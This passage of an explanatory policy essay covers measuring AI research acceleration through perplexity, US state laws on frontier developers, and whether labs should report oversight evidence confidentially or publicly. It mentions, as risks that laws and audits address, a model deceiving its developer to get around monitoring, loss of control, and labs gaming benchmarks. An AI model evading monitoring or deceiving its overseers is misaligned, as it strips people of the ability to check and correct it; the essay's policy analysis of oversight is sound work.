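"Typical" here means the geometric mean. If the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces of text that came next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity can keep falling long after a model has passed every exam, so labs would not have to keep writing harder ones.

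Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Such training can make models much better at long tasks without making them any better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable.

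Preventing labs from gaming the test would also be hard, since a model predicts text better if its training data included something very similar. Labs would need to agree on a secret set of text and let someone else run the test.

Perplexity could also give a very different picture of acceleration. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses data on how well OpenAI's models predict the company's code. METR calculated that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–2025. This figure is not comparable with the 1.9 for Anthropic, because the company and the measure are different. But it shows that "double the rate of progress" means little until a lab specifies what it is measuring.

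Perplexity doesn't measure oversight either. The requirement to show adequate safeguards before raising a limit is the more promising part of OpenAI's proposal, because it would make further progress depend on evidence about oversight.

### What state law requires

In the United States, three states have passed laws that cover the largest AI developers.

| State | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
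| California (SB 53) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

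California's law comes closest to covering oversight. A developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. But the law doesn't require the developer to report how many hours of review its research needs, how many hours it has available, or how many planted faults its reviewers catch.

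Incident reports won't fill this gap. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. So is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A growing share of unchecked research does not count as an incident. These reports are also lagging indicators, even when they arrive within 72 hours.

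Audits could do more if a developer's framework included measurable promises about oversight, such as how often the developer will test its monitoring. An auditor could then check whether the developer had kept them. But if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, those tasks will be more than ten times as long as they are now when the first year of Illinois audits begins.

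Fist and colleagues go further in a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They want companies to share information about trends and risks in automated research, and Congress to require transparency about how companies manage those risks. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to receive at least $84 million a year and write guidelines for rapid improvements in AI. Incentives would encourage labs that cross a threshold to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or useful applications.

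That response is more gradual than a halt, so a lab might accept it on weaker evidence. Fist and colleagues also name reduced human oversight as one of the two main ways automated research could cause harm. Thresholds for their plan could therefore include direct tests of oversight, though choosing them would take careful work.

### Confidential reporting or publication

The main argument for confidential reporting is that labs will share more. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and internal training data that it would not have published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. If he is right, publishing everything would speed up the research that the threshold is meant to slow or make safer. Labs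 may also be more candid about failures if their admissions don't all end up in the news.

California's law partly takes this approach. It exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law, and lets developers redact trade secrets from their published frameworks if they describe and justify the redactions.

The argument for publication is that a confidential report helps only if the recipient understands it and can act on it. A small nonprofit can't order a lab to slow down, and an underfunded agency may leave a report unread. Publication lets other researchers find mistakes, as METR did with the missing survey answer. It also makes it harder for a company to sound more certain in public than in private. In August, readers were told that the acceleration was less than twofold, but not that Anthropic thought it could plausibly be more.

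A lab could publish its best estimate, the range of uncertainty and its reasons for deciding whether it had crossed the threshold, all without explaining how it trains its models. It could give the supporting evidence in confidence to a public body with the staff to examine it and the power to demand more. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and see METR's full report.

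Measures of oversight should be easier to publish than measures of progress. If a lab reveals that its reviewers catch 60% of planted faults, rivals learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. The lab should still keep the details of the missed faults confidential, because they could help an attacker or an AI system that later trains on the published text.
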